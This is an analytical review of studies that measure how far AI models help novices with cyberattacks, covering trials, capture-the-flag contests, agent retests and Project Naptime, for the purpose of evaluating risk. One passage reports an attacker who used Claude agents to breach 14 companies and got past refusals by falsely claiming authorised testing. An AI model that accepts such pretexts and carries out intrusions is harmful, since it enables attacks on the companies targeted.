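A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Power depends on the size of the effect and the number of people. To compare two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, which means the trial would miss a real effect one time in five.

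Suppose that 20% of novices complete the easiest chain without AI and 38% complete it with AI. The 18-point gain is RAND's figure, but the 20% starting rate is invented for illustration. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.18², or about 96 people in each group.

RAND had about 78 people in each group, some of them technical participants. If half were novices, there would be about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. A trial of that size would have only about a 43% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. The 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from about −2 to +38 points, which is consistent both with AI giving no help and with AI almost tripling a novice's chance of success.

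Detecting smaller effects requires far larger trials. RAND would have needed nearly 1,100 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 25%, a five-point gain like the one among technical participants.

Meta's result is just as uncertain. A rough calculation that treats each completed phase as an independent event gives a range from 24% fewer phases with Llama 3 to 95% more, so Wan and colleagues can't rule out that the model nearly doubled the number a novice could complete.

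Neither trial could meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for claiming safety, which requires the effect to fall within limits chosen beforehand. If the limit were ten percentage points, an interval that reached 38 would far exceed it.

In both trials, novices gained more than experienced participants did. This is only weak evidence that chatbots help novices more, because two small trials could easily show the same pattern by chance.

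Researchers studying biological risks have met the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week randomised laboratory trial. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the trial had 153 novices and found no significant gain on its main measure but modest benefits at intermediate steps.

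### The same challenges with a coding agent

Four weeks after RAND published its trial, some of the same researchers published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the trial's challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using two publicly available models from 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and otherwise stepped in only when a program had stopped responding. In the trial, people with chatbots had almost never finished the harder challenges in eight hours.

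Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. They did not test this with novices, but the inference is strong because the prompts required so little of the person writing them. A novice would still have to notice when a program had stopped and restart it, which is much easier than carrying out the attack.

The retest replaced chatbots with an agent and models from 2025 with models from 2026, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. To separate them, RAND would have to run a 2025 model as an agent, or give novices a chatbot based on Opus 4.6.

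The runs were also not fully independent. In one case, an agent saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treated this as a warning about real networks, where a company may clean up only part of an earlier break-in. The reuse also gave at least one agent an easier task than the human participants had.

The retest used vulnerable systems without defenders, so it does not show that a novice could use an agent to attack a company that monitors its network. Sperisen and colleagues wanted future tests to include active defenders. They also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled people could exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. That assumption goes beyond their experiment, but it covers only systems whose owners have not fixed known flaws.

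When RAND published its trial in May 2026, the result was already out of date as a guide to what novices could do, because the retest describes AI as it stood in April. The chatbot format was out of date before the trial began. A month earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had reported that a criminal was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort money from organisations.

### Helping a person and replacing their skill

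A chatbot's advice is useful only if its user can carry it out and report back the relevant parts of the output. An agent carries out the steps and reads the output itself, so it doesn't depend on the user's ability in the same way.

Suppose an attack takes 20 correct actions in a row. The model proposes the right action 97% of the time, and a beginner carries it out and reports the result correctly 90% of the time. If there are no second attempts, their chance of success together is:

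(0.97 × 0.90)²⁰ ≈ 7%

If an agent built on the same model has a 97% chance of completing each of 20 steps, its chance of completing them all is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a trial with a chatbot can find a small uplift even when the model can already supply nearly all the information the attack requires. Real agents can also retry a failed action many more times than a person would, which increases their advantage.

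Removing the person helps only once the model is reliable enough. If a weaker model is right only 80% of the time, an agent using it succeeds about 1% of the time, while an expert who catches half of the model's mistakes and makes none of their own would succeed about 12% of the time.

Wan and colleagues also ran Llama 3 models, including the 405B, as agents against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. In 85 runs, the models found open services but never successfully exploited one. A chatbot trial was therefore a fair test of what most people could get from Llama 3 in 2024, although Wan and colleagues acknowledged that a better scaffold might have improved the agents' results.

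A university contest gives more direct evidence that the human user can be the limiting factor. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges, and analysed 2,299 chat messages. Many participants had planned to work step by step with the assistant, but they increasingly handed it whole tasks as the contest went on.

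Experienced participants gave the AI useful technical detail, while less experienced ones often left out information or repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer. Tang and colleagues concluded that poor prompts and missing context usually held teams back more than the models' reasoning did. But the participants mostly blamed the AI for flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that did not work.

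During the contest, Tang and colleagues also tested 12 combinations of autonomous agent and model on the same challenges. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. Because it was the best of 12, its rank is better evidence of what a well-chosen agent could do than of what a typical one could. People using the assistant also had a range of models to choose from, so the choice of model may explain some of the gap between people and agents. But the results fit the idea that an agent succeeds partly by avoiding its user's mistakes.

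Some beginners learned from the assistant and solved challenges that they could not otherwise have approached, which resembles RAND's onboarding effect. Participants who knew little about these contests but had often used AI for security problems also scored competitively. Skill with AI could partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge, so the "novices" in an uplift trial can differ greatly in how well they use AI.

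AI can replace an attacker's skill in the same way outside a test. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, which the security research group OALABS recovered from a compromised server. The attacker gave vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote exploits and collected data. He usually got past refusals by claiming that he was doing authorised testing.

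The logs showed break-ins at at least 14 companies but did not confirm that he made any money. He carelessly asked Claude for help with a CV that contained his full name. Nobody knows how many of the companies he could have breached with ordinary tools, so we can't measure uplift from this case. But in these attacks the agent did most of the technical work that would once have required a skilled person.

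IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reported a related pattern in Anthropic's review of 832 banned accounts: the least-skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that using a wide range of techniques is no longer a reliable sign of expertise, though the counts don't show whether the techniques worked.

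### Contests between AI-assisted and human teams

Hacking contests draw many more participants than Meta or RAND could recruit. In November 2025, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Human-only teams entered separately from teams that used AI agents under human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved one or more, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

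Hack The Box called the contest the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. The teams faced the same challenges at the same time, but they chose whether to enter with AI. People who can connect an agent to a contest may be more skilled or committed than the average entrant, and they might have done better even without AI. Attracting more teams wouldn't remove this problem, but random assignment, which RAND uses, does.

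The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. AI may help weaker teams most, which the Meta and RAND results weakly support. But self-selection could also explain the difference. If many of the human-only teams were casual entrants who soon gave up, the gap would be widest at the bottom even if AI gave every serious team the same help.

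The figures on speed seem to contradict those on success. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams that used AI. Among all teams that solved anything, the AI teams were slightly slower on average, although the top AI teams were several times faster than their human rivals. The average may be slower because AI let weaker teams solve challenges that similar human teams never finished. Those slow successes would raise the AI teams' average time, while the human teams' failures would be left out of theirs.

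In the November 2025 contest, the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Pogorelec (2026) reported this result in August 2026, in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. It is not evidence about the models available in August, which were considerably stronger.

Hack The Box also studied a 2026 contest for company security teams. Its report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, counted 93 AI agent accounts across 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had at least one such account. The company, which sells training for people and AI agents, cautioned that this does not prove the agents made the teams better. The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, although people may also have used AI through their own accounts.

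Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, compared one beginner with 29 people who had tried the same Austrian contest challenges and reported their own results. The beginner, an undergraduate who used an agent framework, was one of the two authors. Schachner and Wachter concluded that the framework made it easier to get started, and sensibly declined to run significance tests on a single person. The study gives a useful account of how a beginner works with an agent, but it can't estimate how much the agent helped her.

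## Why the assessments agreed, and where they differed

The assessors in the nine cases tested different models in different ways, and most of them still concluded that the help was limited.

| Assessor | Model | What they measured | Baseline | Did the model act in a loop? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies and two academic groups, 2022–23 | ChatGPT and other OpenAI models | Whether models could write malware; what criminals posted | None for uplift | Rarely | Divided: working code, but people had to design the program |
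| OpenAI, March 2023 | Unfinished versions of GPT-4 | Experts' attempts at phishing and at finding and exploiting flaws | Existing tools, without figures | Not reported for the cyber tests | Help with phishing and explaining code, little with break-ins |
| Happe's and Deng's groups, 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others | Attacks on practice machines | Professional testers, in one study | Yes for Happe, no for Deng | Good at single steps, poor at long tests |
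| Tann's, Yang's and Shao's groups, 2023–24 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and others | Capture-the-flag challenges | Contest teams, in one study | Yes, except for Tann | Many easy challenges solved, few long ones |
| NCSC, January 2024 | None in particular | Attackers' likely gains over two years | Attackers' existing methods | Not applicable | Most help with phishing, research and stolen data |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | OpenAI's models | Account records of five state-linked groups | None | Not reported | "Limited, incremental" help |
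| Google, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI, 2023–24 | Gemini, Claude 3, GPT-4o and five unnamed models | Hacking challenges and expert tasks | Risk thresholds, at two developers | Yes | Failed most expert or long tasks |
| Fang and colleagues, February to June 2024 | GPT-4 and others | Attacks on test websites and known flaws | Two free tools, in two of three papers | Yes | Could exploit many flaws without human help |
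| Wan and colleagues, July 2024 | Llama 3 405B | People attacking practice machines | The same people with a search engine | No | No significant gain |

Only Wan and colleagues gave people similar tasks with and without a model, so the other assessments had to infer uplift from other evidence. The assessments were also less independent than they look. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers and found that all but one used OpenAI's models. AISI also used hacking tools from Shao and colleagues' study, and Wan and colleagues thanked Rohlf, the main critic of the Illinois papers, for guidance throughout their work.

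The assessments may have agreed because the models were weak, the tests missed some of their ability, the comparisons were demanding, or the samples were too small to reveal a moderate gain.

### Weak models

Assessors repeatedly found that models lost track of earlier results, invented commands, and stayed with a plan after it had failed. These faults are consistent with the models succeeding on short tasks and failing on long ones.

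A crude test could produce the same pattern, so the best evidence comes from models that had good support. AISI's 2024 scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, a public test for general-purpose assistants, when the best scaffold scored 32%. AISI also allowed up to 10 million tokens for each long task, but the models still completed none of them, although these tasks involved software engineering rather than hacking. GPT-4o later barely got started on AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The models of the time probably couldn't have carried out long attacks in any set-up that an ordinary attacker could have built.

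Stronger models soon did much better on short tasks. In *HonestCyberEval* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded on 92.85% of the software exploitation tasks, while o3-mini had only moderate success. Longer attacks remained difficult. *PACEbench* (2025) found that several models could exploit a particular flaw on an isolated machine, but none managed it when the vulnerable machine was among harmless ones. The paper still listed restrictive context windows as a likely cause, although windows had grown greatly since 2023.

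### Project Naptime

The best evidence that early tests missed some of the models' ability comes from a rerun of Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). In the original study, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues gave models small programs with planted flaws, most of them generated at random so that no model could have memorised the answers. The model had to read a whole program and reply with one input that would trigger the flaw, without running the program or writing out its reasoning first. Most models scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests, in which an input has to run past the memory the program set aside for it.

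Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult, because human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. In June 2024 they described Project Naptime, an agent that could browse the code, run Python, use a debugger and submit its answer for automatic checking, with up to 16 steps per attempt. In the table, a score of 1 means complete success.

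| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

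Project Naptime's headline figure, an improvement of up to 20 times, compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 in Meta's paper with its score of 1.00 in Naptime. Extra attempts alone helped little. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 after 20 attempts, and all of its solutions were partial. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt.

With Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo looked equally weak after 20 attempts, so the original test had hidden a large difference between them. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved in Naptime, which suggests that tools can't help a model that can't use them. But the prompt may also have lowered its score, because it did not state that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5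 Turbo to improve similarly.

The gains were smaller on the memory-corruption tests, in which the model had to crash a program. GPT-4 Turbo at first scored 0.76, while the previous best for any model was 0.24. But an unexpected character could crash some of the programs, and the score fell to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut. The original marking had also missed some successes. With a more consistent tool for detecting memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the uncorrected tests doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, using the same prompt and a single attempt.

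The original buffer-overflow score therefore reflected the test more than GPT-4 Turbo's ability. Palisade's rerun of the InterCode challenges led to a similar conclusion about capture-the-flag scores. Glazunov and Brand still thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect researchers' daily work, and they did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Each test program was certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look.

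Less than five months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found its first real flaw in SQLite. Willison noted in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Glazunov and Brand had already tested in June. A better set-up and a well-chosen task may have mattered more here than a new generation of models.

### Demanding comparisons

OpenAI asked whether GPT-4 improved on existing tools. Wan and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that there was no evidence that AI outperformed traditional tools and manual techniques at finding and exploiting flaws in real programs. Neither comparison measures how much a model helps a beginner. Meta's trial did include novices, but only those who could use a Linux terminal, which excluded many of those with the most to learn.

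These comparisons are sensible for judging marginal risk, but they explain only part of the agreement because many assessors measured no baseline. Only two of the 18 prototypes in Happe and Cito's review were compared with traditional hacking tools, and both were from the Illinois group. Weak baselines can also make a model look better than it is. In its baseline mode, the scanner ZAP stops after one minute by default, so a score of zero for ZAP means little unless the researchers also report its settings.

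Wan and colleagues instead based their overall verdict on a comparison with other leading models, and found that Llama 3's risks were similar. This comparison is relevant to deciding whether to release one more model. But if every developer uses it, each new model can look harmless while the help available from all of them keeps growing.

### Small samples

Meta's trial had too few participants to rule out a substantial gain, and tests of models working alone had too few runs. Happe and Cito found between one and six runs per model, with a median of five. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Only six of the 18 prototypes came with a record of partial progress, so most studies gave a model that failed at the last step the same score as one that failed at the first.

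Other common flaws made the models look better. Most of the tests used a single machine, and none had active defenders. The models' training data may have included the published solutions. Mistakes also mattered less on the practice machines than on real ones, where a failed exploit can crash the target and end the attack. Correcting all the flaws would therefore have raised some scores and lowered others.

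### How much each explanation accounts for

Assessors agreed that AI could not carry out a whole attack alone, most likely because the models were weak. Better testing would have raised many of the scores on short tasks, but the models failed at long tasks even with good scaffolds.

Demanding comparisons and small samples matter more for the claim that models gave people little help, which was the least secure part of the consensus. Only Meta had tested this claim directly, and its trial could not distinguish a useless model from a fairly useful one.

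The first two explanations also depend on each other. When the models had 20 attempts at the buffer-overflow tests, Naptime's tools added 0.02 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and 0.80 to GPT-4 Turbo's. A simple test might therefore measure a weak model fairly well but greatly underestimate its successor. Assessors who kept using the same test would then have missed much of the improvement.

### From "limited now" to "limited soon"

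A test result applies to one model in one set-up on one date. To conclude that models would stay limited, a reader also had to assume slow progress, and a single round of tests gave no evidence of that.

The assumption is especially risky for long attacks, where a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing 30 independent steps in a row rises from 4% to 55%.

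Several assessors warned against reading too much into their results:

- OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 continued a trend towards cheaper attacks, and that its expert testing was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.
- Bhatt and colleagues limited their verdict to models "in their present states" and thought that skill at exploitation might grow with general coding ability.
- AISI called its results "only a snapshot" and noted that people might use the models in ways it had not anticipated.
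- Glazunov and Brand warned that poor testing methods could cause people to overlook a breakthrough.

These warnings did not always reach readers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* summarised AISI's results under the heading "LLMs are Limited Tools for Cyber-Attackers", which left out the qualification. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* was more careful, adding "(yet)" to its statement that GPT-4 could not provide the key to a hacking disaster. Dark Reading's headline, *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, exaggerated in the opposite direction by generalising from 13 successes on a selected set of 15 flaws.

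Some forecasters assumed that the models' limits would last. The NCSC and Germany's BSI both expected no significant breakthrough, but their forecasts could quickly become outdated even without one. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, the models' success rate rose almost fivefold between early 2024 and 2025.

### Phishing, novices and forecasts

Phishing was the main exception to the findings of limited uplift. A phishing message is short, and a person can correct its mistakes in a minute, so the models' usual faults matter much less. OpenAI, the NCSC and the BSI all thought AI could help with phishing, but they were less clear about how much. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "not a ready-made upgrade" to existing methods of social engineering.

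To measure this ability, Wan and colleagues had each model hold 250 conversations in which it tried to persuade a simulated victim, played by another language model, to do something unsafe. Four people graded ten of each model's conversations on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open French model, averaged 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help attackers run moderately convincing phishing campaigns on a larger scale. But the simulated victims may not have behaved like people, and the study included no messages written by human attackers, so it did not measure uplift.

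The assessors also had different attackers in mind. Glazunov and Brand judged whether AI was useful to professional researchers, and OpenAI's comparison with existing tools is most relevant to people who can already use those tools. The NCSC expected AI to lower the barrier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. These views are compatible, because a model can teach a beginner things that an expert already knows.

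The NCSC's near-certainty that attacks would increase is compatible with the models' low test scores, because AI can increase the number of attacks without making each one more effective. If AI lets a criminal send twice as many phishing messages and the same share succeed, the number of victims doubles. The laboratory tests measured success at separate tasks, so they could not have detected this kind of harm.

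### The assessors' interests

Developers had the most to gain from a finding of limited uplift, because it made a model easier to release. Security companies benefit when customers are worried. Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, wrote that it can be hard to separate genuine threats from hype when these vendors drive the discussion. Government agencies also have an interest in issuing warnings, which help the NCSC persuade organisations to improve their defences. Academics attract attention with striking results.

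The assessors' conclusions match these interests only loosely. HYAS and Sophos both sell protection, but HYAS promoted AI-written malware as a serious threat while Sophos reported that criminals were sceptical. AISI exists because the British government thought advanced AI might be dangerous, so it had little reason to play down the models' abilities. Yet it found, as the developers did, that the models struggled with long tasks. This is good evidence that commercial interests did not produce the main finding.

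OpenAI's later ratings are also evidence against the view that developers simply hid risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. This evidence is limited, however, because OpenAI could still release the model with those safeguards, and a High rating also advertises the model's capability.

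Developers' interests may have had more influence on what they chose to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew about uplift trials, but neither had published one for cybersecurity by mid-2024. Such a trial would have taken time and might have produced an unwelcome result. A developer that wanted to release its model could have avoided the most relevant test without misreporting any results.
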